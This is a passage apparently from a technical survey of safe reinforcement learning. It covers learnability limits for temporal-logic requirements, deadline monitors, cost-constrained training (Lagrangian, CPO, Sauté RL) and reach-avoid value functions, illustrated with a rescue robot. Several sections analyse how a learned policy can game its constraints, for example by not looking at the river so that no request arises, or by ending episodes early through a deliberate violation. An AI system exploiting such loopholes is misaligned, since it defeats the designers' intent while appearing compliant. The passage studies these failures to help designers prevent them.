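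The 100% rates for PPO are encouraging, but they don't establish satisfaction with probability 1. Zeitler and colleagues selected the best policy from each training run, and even 100 test episodes without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Their penalty was also smaller than the theorem requires. With a discount factor of 0.995 and episodes of 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500, or 200 when discounted to the start of the episode. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes loses only 2 on average, and it may make up for that by using the experimental controller more often. The networks also had access to the elapsed time throughout, so they had no need to learn to keep visiting the region after an episode would have ended.

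In a second set of experiments, a satellite had to reach a target orbit with as little thrust as possible. The best learned policy used 57% more energy than the theoretical optimum, and 37% more when another satellite was in the way. The result was better on the harder task, which suggests that chance in training mattered more than the obstacle.

### What finitely many samples can guarantee

The theorem's values for $m$, $\xi$ and the penalty depend on the smallest probabilities of certain paths through the MDP, which a learner usually doesn't know. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study what a learner can guarantee without knowing these probabilities. They use the standard definition of a probably approximately correct (PAC) learner. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the learner must,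 with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the requirement is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may grow polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but it may not depend on the transition probabilities.

Yang and colleagues prove that a requirement in linear temporal logic is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. For example, "someone pulls the person out within 20 steps of the start" is finitary, but "someone eventually pulls the person out" is not.

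To see why, suppose the person is trapped behind a lock gate, and the robot must pull one of two levers at every step. One lever opens the gate and the other jams it permanently. Each pull takes effect with a small probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. In a second environment the levers are swapped. In either environment, a robot that keeps pulling the lever that opens the gate frees the person with probability 1.

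With probability $(1-p)^N$, none of $N$ pulls during training has any effect, and the robot then knows nothing about which lever is which. Whatever policy it settles on, the first effective pull frees the person in one environment and jams the gate in the other, so the policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. It can't be close to optimal in both. In at least one environment, training therefore fails with probability at least $\frac{1}{2}(1-p)^N$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

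$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is 230 pulls if $p = 0.01$, about 23,000 if $p = 0.0001$, and 2.3 million if $p = 0.000001$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

For other requirements, Yang and colleagues look for a loop where staying forever leads to one verdict and leaving, after any number of rounds, can lead to the opposite verdict. Every requirement that is not finitary has such a loop. For the response requirement, the loop is the wait, which is a violation if it lasts forever and harmless if a rescue ends it. They then build a pair of environments in which the run leaves the loop with probability $p$.

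In their experiments, several published algorithms needed far more samples as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001, so a user who doesn't know $p$ can't tell when to stop training.

### A deadline still has an infinite horizon

"The gate never jams" is a safety property, but it is just as hard to learn as the liveness property, because the same policies satisfy both properties in both environments. Turning a liveness property into a safety property therefore doesn't make it learnable. Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements in general.

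This applies even to deadlines. "Every request gets an answer within $k$ steps" is a safety property, and each request is settled within $k$ steps of arriving. But requests can arrive at any time, so no fixed number of steps settles the whole requirement. A run can meet every deadline for a million steps and then violate the requirement when a person falls in and waits too long.

Suppose the robot can use two delivery routes. One is harmless. On the other, each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of knocking someone into the water at a spot the robot can't reach within $k$ steps. If the robot makes 100,000 training trips on the dangerous route, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no accident. If it then uses that route forever, it will miss a deadline with probability 1, but on a mission of 1,000 trips the risk is only 0.1%.

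Alur and colleagues call this sensitivity a lack of robustness. They give an MDP in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities changes the optimal policy for a safety requirement, and the new policy satisfies the requirement with probability 0 in the original MDP. Discounted rewards are robust because events far in the future hardly affect the total. So if a reduction from safety requirements to discounted rewards works step by step and doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, it can't guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the requirement. This doesn't contradict the reduction by Zeitler and colleagues, whose penalties depend on those probabilities.

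A designer who wants a finite-sample guarantee can limit both the length of the mission and the wait for each answer. The property "every request in the first $H$ steps gets an answer within $k$ steps" is finitary. If the robot has overlooked a transition of probability $p$, a run takes it within $H + k$ steps with probability at most $(H+k)\,p$, so overlooking a transition that is too rare to appear in training changes the probability of satisfying the property only slightly. The number of samples needed still grows with the length of the mission.

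Yang and colleagues list other ways around their result. The learner can report the best $\varepsilon$ it has achieved, though this may be 1, which gives no guarantee. The designer can relax the meaning of the temporal operators, for example by discounting. Or the designer can supply a lower bound on the transition probabilities, which Daca and colleagues also assume to recognise a run that is stuck.

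### Guarantees in the limit

A weaker guarantee is that the learner's policies become optimal if training continues forever. Two papers from 2026 prove this for reachability, the task of maximising the probability of reaching a target. Requirements in linear temporal logic reduce to reachability in a product MDP, where the target is the set of states from which some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1. Finding that set requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

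Palasamudram and colleagues let the learner guess the missing lower bound on the transition probabilities. At stage $k$ the learner assumes that every possible transition has probability at least $2^{-k}$. It simulates the MDP often enough that, if this guess is right, it obtains a policy within $2^{-k}$ of the optimum with failure probability at most $2^{-k}$. The guess is right from some stage on. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once $2^{-k}$ is smaller than this gap, any such policy within $2^{-k}$ of the optimum is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the learner eventually produces only optimal policies.

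This is stronger than a guarantee that the policies' values approach the optimum, but the learner can't tell when it has reached that stage. If neither lever at the lock has ever had an effect, both may be useless, or $p$ may be smaller than every guess so far. The proven lower bound on the gap is also extremely small. For 5 states, 2 actions and probabilities in multiples of one tenth, it is about $10^{-29}$, and $2^{-k}$ doesn't get that small until stage 97.

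The method did much better in practice. Palasamudram and colleagues ran a version with practical shortcuts on nine standard benchmarks, and the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one benchmark, a model of philosophers who share forks, the learner's bounds on the optimal value began to converge only around stage 16, so for most of the training it had an optimal policy but could not show that the policy was optimal.

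The method stores an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. Chang and Bansal avoid this with Quasar, a form of Q-learning that keeps one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ it applies

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that shrinks over time. The values are fixed at 1 in target states and 0 in other terminal states. No discount factor appears, so the usual convergence proof fails. Chang and Bansal replace it with one based on the expected time until the run ends. In their benchmarks, a version that updates each episode backwards needed far fewer samples than the earlier method.

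Without the assumption that there are no end components outside the terminal states, the update rule would not determine the values uniquely. If the robot can move back and forth between cells 2 and 3, the value of each cell may depend only on the other, and values of 1 for both satisfy the update rule even if the true probability of a rescue is lower. Collapsing end components removes the problem, but the learner needs some knowledge of the transitions to find them.

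For a single request, a deadline removes these end components without any such knowledge, because every wait ends within $k+1$ steps in a rescue or in $\bot$. If the rescue counts as the target and both outcomes end the run, Quasar converges in the limit to a policy that maximises the probability of meeting the deadline. The deadline doesn't provide a finite-sample guarantee when requests keep arriving.

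The methods in both papers maximise only the probability of reaching the target, so they don't cover the original problem of maximising a delivery reward subject to the duty. They also don't limit how many people the robot leaves in the water while it is learning.

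## Turning the error state into a cost constraint

The limits on learning described above apply to every algorithm, but a designer can still train a policy to avoid an error state. The procedure has six steps.

1. Write the requirement, and define $c$ and $e$ so that a sensor or simulator can evaluate them at every step.
2. Build a monitor that keeps the necessary memory, such as a waiting flag or a counter.
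3. Combine the monitor with the original MDP into a product MDP.
4. Charge a cost of 1 on the step that enters the error state $\bot$, and 0 on every other step.
5. Choose a budget $\delta$, the highest acceptable probability of a violation.
6. Train a policy on the product MDP to earn as much reward as possible with an expected cost of at most $\delta$.

The examples below use the deadline monitor, since a loop detector raises too many false alarms in a random environment.

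### The product MDP

A monitor consists of a finite set $Q$ of memory values, an initial value $q_{\text{init}}$ and a rule $U$ that computes the next value from the present one and the new state. For a deadline of $k$ steps, $Q$ contains the counter values from 0 to $k+1$, and $U$ is the counting rule given earlier. The states of the product MDP are pairs $(s,q)$, and its transition probabilities are

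$$P^\otimes\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = U(q,s'),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A run starts in $(s_0, U(q_{\text{init}}, s_0))$ because someone may already be in the water at the first step. The error state $\bot$ stands for all pairs whose counter has reached $k+1$.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, let the cost of a step depend on the state it leads to. In that form, the cost is

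$$C(x,a,x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \neq \bot \text{ and } x' = \bot,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are states of the product.

### Why the expected cost is the probability of a violation

Let $T$ be the step at which a run enters $\bot$, with $T = \infty$ if it never does. As explained earlier, a run can pay the cost only once, so the expected total is the probability of entering $\bot$:

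$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} C(x_t,a_t,x_{t+1})\right] = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(T < \infty).$$

This probability is defined in the product MDP, so we still need to show that the corresponding probability in the original system is the same. The rule $U$ is deterministic, so each run of the original system corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. The product run enters $\bot$ exactly when the original run misses a deadline. *RECREG* proves the equality in this way for all regular safety properties.

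A run that never enters $\bot$ also satisfies $G(c \to F e)$. The probability that someone stays in the water forever is therefore also at most $\delta$, and it is lower than $\delta$ if some missed deadlines end in a late rescue.

Like the switching method described earlier, the constraint allows the robot to neglect its duty in some runs. If neglect earns more reward, an optimal policy will use the whole budget for it.

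### What the policy has to see

In the bridge example, the state already shows who is in the water, so a waiting flag adds no information. The flag matters if $c$ is a brief signal, such as a radio call that lasts one step. Without the flag, a robot that sees only its own cell in the corridor has to act the same way whether or not someone has called. It can meet the deadline only by visiting the riverbank regularly, so it makes fewer deliveries.

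The counter matters in both cases. Suppose a robot with a package is 10 steps from the person, and finishing the delivery first would add 15 steps. The robot can do both if 40 steps remain, but not if 20 remain. Without the counter, it has to make the same choice each time, and the only safe choice is to go straight to the person.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) measured an effect of this kind in *Sauté RL*. Their learners receive a budget for the total cost of a run, and the remaining budget is part of the state. When they removed the remaining budget from the state in a double-pendulum task, the policy spent much less of its budget and did the task considerably worse. In a simpler pendulum task, removing it did little harm because the test runs all started near the same position and used up the budget at similar rates.

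A visible counter also lets the robot postpone every rescue until the last moment. A designer who prefers prompt rescues could give the counter to the part of the learner that estimates future costs and withhold it from the policy. The robot would then finish some rescues early, and would probably deliver fewer packages.

The product MDP is larger than the original, but the learner doesn't have to explore every counter value separately. Because the designer knows $U$, the learner can use one observed move from $s$ to $s'$ to work out what would have happened at every counter value, and update its estimates for all of them. *RECREG* calls these extra updates counterfactual experiences. With an automaton of 22 states, two learning algorithms had trouble converging quickly without them.

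### How discounting hides late violations

Most reinforcement learning software discounts costs in the same way as rewards. The expected cost is then $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T]$ instead of $\Pr_\pi(T < \infty)$, and the two can differ greatly. If a violation is certain to occur at step 200 and $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted cost is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.134,$$

so a budget of 0.15 accepts it. If someone is in the water from the start and the deadline is 200 steps, the robot can ignore them in every run and stay within this budget. With a deadline of 459 steps, even a budget of 0.01 would allow it.

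The learner can also lower its discounted cost by postponing failure. A robot that answers every request for 300 steps and then stops helping has a discounted cost of at most 0.049, although it eventually misses a deadline in every run if people keep falling in. Discounting has the same effect as ending each run with probability 1% after every step.

**An undiscounted cost estimate.** The learner can keep two estimates, one for the discounted reward and one for the undiscounted cost. The cost estimate satisfies

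$$V_C(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C(x,a,x') + V_C(x')\big], \qquad V_C(\bot) = 0,$$

and can't exceed 1. *RECREG* uses a variant called eventual discounting, in which costs are undiscounted until the violation, after which the run incurs a discounted cost at every step. All violating runs then have the same total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, however late the violation comes. As with Quasar, the undiscounted equation may have several solutions for safe states that lead only to each other. The convergence proof in *RECREG* starts all estimates at 0, which keeps the values of such states correct in a table. A neural network offers no such protection, because an update for one state also changes its estimates for others.

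Using two discount factors can make the best policy depend on the elapsed time. Early rewards count for more than late ones, while a violation counts the same at any time, so it can be better to take risks early and be careful later.

If each mission has a finite horizon of $H$ steps, the designer can sum the cost without discounting, and the expected sum is the probability of a violation during the mission. The estimates are well defined because every run ends. The policy needs the remaining time as an input, and the constraint does not cover what happens after step $H$.

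A tighter budget can guarantee a violation probability of at most $\delta$. If all violations come by step $H$, each adds at least $\gamma^H$ to the discounted cost, so a budget of $\gamma^H \delta$ is enough. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $H = 200$, this budget is 0.0013. For $H = 1{,}000$ it is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, which is far too small to check by sampling. The tighter budget also rules out acceptable policies whose rare violations come early.

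For missions of known length, the finite horizon is the most dependable of these remedies. A robot that runs indefinitely needs the undiscounted estimate. A tighter budget is useful mainly when the software supports nothing else.

### Lagrangian training

The most common way to train under a cost constraint is to put a price on the cost. The Lagrangian method introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and looks for a solution of

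$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \delta\big).$$

For a given $\lambda$, the policy learns from the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, so $\lambda$ is the price of one violation in units of reward. After each batch of episodes, the learner adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - \delta)\big),$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is the share of episodes in the batch that ended in $\bot$, and $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they stay below it.

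Suppose that ignoring a person earns the robot 10 more units of reward than rescuing them, and that the policy always adapts fully to the current $\lambda$. Let $\delta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$. While $\lambda$ is below 10, the robot ignores everyone, and each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.099. After 102 updates, $\lambda$ exceeds 10 and the robot starts to rescue people. Each update then lowers $\lambda$ by 0.001. After about 99 of these updates, $\lambda$ drops below 10 and the robot ignores everyone again for one update. The average violation rate over the cycle is 1%, exactly the budget. But no single policy in the cycle has this rate, and an engineer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a robot that never rescues anyone.

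Real policies adapt more slowly, but oscillation is a familiar problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and adjusts the multiplier with a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances. The usual update and PID Lagrangian, an earlier method that also reacts to the size and trend of the violation, are both special cases of this controller. The paper reports less oscillation in simulations. Sootla and colleagues found that PID Lagrangian made training steadier in their tasks but led to similar final policies.

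A rare, all-or-nothing cost makes the multiplier harder to adjust. If the true violation rate is 1%, a batch of 20 episodes contains no violation 82% of the time, and a single violation makes the estimate jump to 5%. Estimating the rate with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point takes about 1,600 episodes. Some software adds to the problem by updating the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) points out that the first Adam step depends only on the sign of the violation. On that step, a batch slightly over the limit raises the multiplier as much as one in which every episode fails.

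Early in training, the problem is the opposite. An untrained robot misses nearly every deadline, so the cost is 1 whatever it does, and the learner can't tell which actions would help until it happens to complete a rescue. One remedy is reward shaping, which adds small intermediate signals. *RECREG* tested a version based on the automaton's distance from its initial state and found that it made learning more stable. That version would not help with a deadline counter, because a rescue resets the counter from any value in a single step, so a useful signal has to reflect the robot's progress towards the person.

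Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that constrained methods like the Lagrangian method give no safety guarantee during learning. An exact solution satisfies the constraint on average, but the last policy of a training run may not be an exact solution, as the example shows.

### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, tries to respect the budget after every update. It restricts each new policy to a neighbourhood of the current one, where data from the current policy can still predict the new cost. The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, which is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with what the current policy would do. Among the policies near $\pi_i$, CPO chooses the one with the highest predicted reward for which

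$$J_C(\pi_i) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le \delta.$$

The states in this average come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy then satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{i+1}) \le \delta + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\kappa$ limits the average change in the policy (measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions), and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state.

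This bound is too weak to be useful for an error state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a typical $\kappa$ of 0.01, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Since the cost can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0007, and limiting the excess to 0.01 requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.000007. Yet in a state where the robot can only just reach the person in time, a single action can change the probability of a violation from 0 to 1. The bound also applies to discounted costs and grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for the undiscounted cost required for the reduction.

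CPO may still perform better than its bound guarantees, but it needs a reasonable starting policy. An untrained robot far exceeds the cost limit, and there may be no nearby policy that meets the constraint. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) addresses this by projecting each update onto the set of policies that satisfy the predicted constraint. Both methods still have the sampling problem, because they estimate $A_C$ from runs that may contain no violations. After training, CPO limits the average cost over all runs, as the Lagrangian method does.

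### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Sootla and colleagues replace the limit on the average by a limit on every run. Their method, Sauté RL, adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at $z_0 = d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C_t}{\gamma_C},$$

where $C_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $\gamma_C$ is the discount factor for costs. (In the experiments $\gamma_C = 1$, so there is no discounting bias.) As soon as $z$ falls below 0, the learner receives a penalty $n$ at each step in place of its normal reward. Any standard algorithm can train on the altered MDP. In the limit of an infinite penalty, an optimal policy with a finite value stays within the budget with probability 1.

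For an error state with a single cost of 1, the remaining budget $z$ adds no new information, because for any $0 \le d < 1$ it is negative exactly when the run has entered $\bot$. The method then amounts to a fixed penalty in $\bot$, and it can't express the rule that at most 1% of runs may fail. The robot with the rope can't meet any finite deadline with probability 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. With a finite $n$, the learner trades violations against reward.

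The method is more useful if the cost accumulates. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step that someone waits, with $\gamma_C = 1$ and $d = k$. For a single request, $z$ is then a countdown to the deadline. If several people fall in one after another, the constraint limits their total waiting time, which is stricter than a separate deadline for each. If the robot instead incurs a cost of 1 per missed deadline, $d = 3$ would allow three late rescues in each run.

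Sootla and colleagues evaluated five trained policies per method on 100 runs each. In a pendulum task, the policies from Sauté RL stayed within the budget on every run, while those from Lagrangian methods and CPO sometimes exceeded it. In a harder navigation task, Sauté RL also exceeded the budget on a few runs. Even 500 runs without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%. The costs in the pendulum tasks build up gradually as the pendulum moves through a forbidden range of angles, which gives the learner much more information than a single cost at a deadline. Raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced violations in the double pendulum task, but some returned at values of 10,000 and more, probably for numerical reasons.

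Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces their number by adjusting the initial budget as training proceeds. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), later work on such budgets proves that planning is computationally hard under some limits that apply to every run. That work also gives sample guarantees for learning the smallest feasible budget, but only if a lower bound on the transition probabilities is known, which is the same assumption needed to recognise a stuck run.

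### Measured results on deadline requirements

*RECREG*'s Seaquest experiment, which has a 30-step deadline for surfacing with a diver, also includes the standard constrained methods. The table gives the average score and violation rate, with standard errors, over five training runs. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains on simulated play. The augmented Lagrangian adds another penalty term to the usual one, and AMBS is an earlier shield.

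| Method | Score | Violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no constraint | 2,440 ± 400 | 17.9 ± 5.8 |
| DreamerV3, augmented Lagrangian | 580 ± 54 | 1.9 ± 0.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 80 ± 11 | 16.8 ± 2.2 |
| CPO | 342 ± 17 | 22.0 ± 4.5 |
| DreamerV3, AMBS shield | 2,480 ± 483 | 2.0 ± 0.8 |
| DreamerV3, *RECREG* shield | 2,700 ± 364 | 2.5 ± 0.7 |

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO scored far less than the unconstrained agent and broke the rule about as often. The augmented Lagrangian made violations rare but lost three quarters of the score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which had no learned model of the game. They also discounted costs by 0.95 per step, so a missed deadline 30 steps ahead counted for only 0.21, and their cost limit was 1, which is very loose for an all-or-nothing cost. The results therefore don't show how well the standard methods could do with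 an undiscounted cost and a suitable limit.

These methods did better on a smaller problem in the same paper. On a grid of 225 cells, an agent that enters a certain kind of cell must complete a short task elsewhere within 10 steps. Over the last 100 episodes of ten training runs, CPO violated this rule in 2.6% of episodes, PPO-Lagrangian in 3.2% and TRPO-Lagrangian, a variant that limits the size of each policy change, in 2.1%. *RECREG* gives the allowed rate as 2.5% in one place and 1% in another. All three methods came close to 2.5%, but none met the 1% limit. They earned between 11 and 21 units of reward, while the *RECREG* shield earned 26 with a violation rate of 2.1%.

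On another grid, where the agent had to cross a slippery bridge without touching lava, all three constrained methods earned no reward, while the shielded agent nearly always got across. The two Lagrangian methods started with multipliers of at least 10, and crossing earned a reward of only 1, so avoiding the bridge was the better choice early in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because CPO has no such initial multiplier and also earned no reward.

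### Practical failures

**Ending the episode on error.** Many training programs stop an episode when the agent reaches an error state. If the robot loses 0.1 reward to energy use at every step and 300 steps remain, stopping avoids a loss of 30, so the robot gains by deliberately missing the deadline whenever $\lambda$ is below 30. It also avoids any penalty for further lateness. If the remaining steps would have earned reward, stopping instead adds a hidden penalty to the violation. If the episode continues after the error, the robot faces no further penalty and can ignore anyone else who falls in. A separate error state for each person, with a small penalty for each late step, avoids these problems.

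An episode shorter than the deadline cannot contain a violation, and somewhat longer episodes still miss many. If requests arrive evenly over a 500-step episode and the deadline is 200 steps, 40% of the deadlines fall after the episode ends. A robot that knows the time can ignore those requests without a recorded violation. The simulator should therefore stop creating requests at some step $H$ and let the episode run for another $k$ steps. It can also start some episodes in the middle of a wait, with the counter already high, so that the learner sees the late stages of a wait more often.

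If a single budget of 0.02 covers both pushing people into the river and failing to rescue them, the learner will use all of it on whichever violation saves more effort. Achiam and colleagues prevent this by allowing a separate cost and limit for each constraint, but each limit still applies to an average over different situations. In the double pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues found that Lagrangian training and CPO favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. If someone falls in at a remote bend of the river in 1% of runs, a budget of 1% lets the robot abandon everyone who falls in there.

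A limit on the probability of a violation given that a request arises would protect these people. Let $Y$ be 1 if the robot misses the deadline for someone at the bend and $R$ be 1 if anyone falls in there. Then

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid R = 1) \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[Y - \delta R] \le 0.$$

This is also a cost constraint, with a cost of $-\delta$ for the first request and $+1$ for a missed deadline. But easy requests increase the allowance, so a robot could gain by pushing people in and pulling them straight out. Preventing this requires a separate constraint on pushing.

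*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network that assigns each state its own multiplier, so the penalty for a violation can be higher in states where the robot would otherwise fail to do the required task.

**Avoiding the request.** A run in which $c$ never holds satisfies the requirement, so the learner may try to prevent $c$. This is desirable if the robot keeps clear of people on the bridge so that nobody falls in. But if $c$ means "the robot's camera detects a person in the water", the robot can satisfy the requirement by never looking at the river. In Seaquest, an agent can comply by not picking up divers, which is one possible explanation for the low score of the augmented Lagrangian. The designer should define $c$ through sensors that the robot doesn't control, or add a requirement to inspect the river at regular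 intervals. Comparing how often $c$ occurs before and after training also helps detect avoidance.

### The bridge example in pseudocode

The algorithm below trains the delivery robot using the Lagrangian method with a finite horizon and undiscounted costs. The robot has one requirement not to push anyone into the water and, for each person $i$, a separate requirement to get that person out within $k$ steps.

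```
input:  deadline k, last step H at which anyone may fall in,
        a budget δ_j for each requirement j,
        step size η, penalty w per person and late step

start with an untrained policy π and λ_j = 0 for every j

repeat until the policy stops improving:
    for each of N episodes:
        reset the simulator and observe the state s
        n_i = 1 if person i is in the water, otherwise 0
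        b_j = 0 for every j                      # error flags
        for t = 0, 1, ..., H + k - 1:
            draw an action a from π( . | s, n, b, t)
            simulate one step, giving s' and reward r
            for each person i:
                if i is in the water: n_i = min(n_i + 1, k + 1)
                otherwise:            n_i = 0
            for each requirement j:
                violated = robot has just pushed someone in   (pushing)
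                           or n_i = k + 1                     (rescue of i)
                cost_j = 1 if violated and b_j = 0, otherwise 0
                if violated: b_j = 1
            r = r - w * (number of people with n_i = k + 1)
            store the step and set s = s'

    estimate the advantage A of each action for the discounted reward
    estimate its advantage A_j for each undiscounted cost
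    improve π with PPO, using A - Σ_j λ_j A_j
    for each j:
        λ_j = max(0, λ_j + η * (average total of cost_j - δ_j))

freeze π and test it on new episodes
accept π only if the test supports every budget δ_j
```

The robot still has the full $k$ steps to rescue someone who falls in at step $H$, because the episode continues until step $H+k$. If it misses one person's deadline, it must still rescue the others on time, and the penalty $w$ gives it a reason to rescue someone even when it is already late.

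The final test is necessary because the multipliers may still be oscillating when training stops. For a budget of 0.01, 299 test episodes without a violation show with 95% confidence that the policy meets the budget. Allowing one violation requires 473 episodes, and the engineer has to choose that number in advance. If the duty rarely arises, every test episode should include a request, since otherwise most episodes would pass however the robot behaves.

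## Value functions and shields that constrain every run

A cost budget limits only the average over runs, so a robot can meet a budget of 1% even if it abandons one person in a hundred forever. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ganai, Gong and colleagues object that designers have to tune such budgets by hand and usually set them above zero, which makes them unsuitable for hard limits such as avoiding collisions.

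A budget of zero would permit violations only with probability 0, but it is difficult to train with. The measured cost can never fall below zero, so in Lagrangian training the penalty for a violation can only rise. When Ganai and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with a zero budget, it caused few violations but earned almost no reward. The methods in this section instead estimate how badly the rest of the run could go from each state, and use that estimate to decide which actions are acceptable there.

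### The worst moment of a run

Let the margin $g(s)$ be positive in states that count as failures and zero or negative in all others. In a deterministic system, the safety value of a state is the largest margin on the rest of the run under the best policy:

$$V(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0}\, g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

In a finite system, $V(s) \le 0$ if and only if some policy can avoid failure forever from $s$.

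Suppose the deadline for a rescue is $k = 20$ steps, and let the margin be $g = n - k$, where the counter $n$ keeps rising after a missed deadline. In one run, three people wait 10 steps each, one after another, and in a second run, one person waits 30 steps. A cost of 1 per step of waiting gives both runs a total of 30, although only the second run misses the deadline. The largest margin is $-10$ in the first run and $+10$ in the second.

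The worst moment is either the present one or a later one, so

$$V(s) = \max\{g(s),\; \min_a V(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. Like the undiscounted equations for costs and reachability, this one may have several solutions. For two safe cells with margin $-1$ that lead only to each other, a value of 5 for both satisfies it as well as the correct value of $-1$. A discounted version has only one solution:

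$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \max\{g(s),\; \min_a V_\gamma(s')\}.$$

If the estimates for the next states change by at most $\epsilon$, the right-hand side changes by at most $\gamma\epsilon$. Repeated updates therefore converge, and for the two cells they converge to $-1$. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) use this version with the signs reversed in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, taking it from earlier work by Fisac and colleagues.

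As with costs, discounting makes distant failures look harmless. Let the margin be $+1$ in the error state $\bot$ and $-1$ elsewhere, so that a positive value means unsafe. If the system will unavoidably enter $\bot$ in $n$ steps, the discounted value is $2\gamma^n - 1$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive only up to $n = 68$. Suppose a robot must reach a person within 100 steps and is 100 steps away. It has to set off at once, and making another delivery first would cause it to miss the deadline. But the value of making that delivery is about $-0.27$, so it looks safe. To avoid such mistakes, the learner has to raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training.

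### Reaching a target without failing on the way

A rescue also requires the robot to reach a target. Hsu and colleagues add a second margin $l(s)$, which is zero or negative in target states and positive elsewhere. A run succeeds if it reaches the target at some step $\tau$ and hasn't failed by then. Its value is

$$\min_{\tau \ge 0}\, \max\{\, l(s_\tau),\; \max_{\kappa \le \tau} g(s_\kappa)\,\},$$

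which is at most 0 exactly when the run succeeds. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest such value that any policy can achieve.

To derive a recursion, separate $\tau = 0$ from the later steps. At $\tau = 0$ the value is $\max\{l(s), g(s)\}$. For later steps, the present margin $g(s)$ still counts, and everything else is in the value of the next state. Therefore

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\max\{l(s), g(s)\},\; \max\{g(s), \min_a V(s')\}\Big\}.$$

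Both terms contain $g(s)$, so it can be taken outside:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{g(s),\; \min\{l(s),\, \min_a V(s')\}\Big\}.$$

The robot must be safe now, and it must either be at the target or be able to move to a state from which it can succeed.

Solving the two problems separately doesn't give the same answer as solving them together. A robot may be able to reach the person it is rescuing by pushing past someone else on the bridge, or avoid pushing anyone by staying where it is, but not do both. Conversely, a robot whose battery is about to fail may be unable to stay safe forever but still able to complete the rescue before the battery fails.

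The recursion again has false solutions. In a loop of safe states with $l = 5$ and $g = -1$, any value between $-1$ and 5 satisfies it, so a learner might conclude that a robot that never sets off will succeed. The discounted version is

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\Big\{g(s),\; \min\{l(s),\, \min_a V_\gamma(s')\}\Big\},$$

and in the loop it gives the correct value of 5. Hsu and colleagues prove that Q-learning based on this equation converges with probability 1 for finitely many states and actions. (Their printed update rule takes a maximum over the next actions where the equation requires a minimum, apparently by mistake.) They also prove that for every $\gamma < 1$, the states with $V_\gamma \le 0$ are a subset of those from which success is really possible. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this subset grows towards the full set, under mild conditions.

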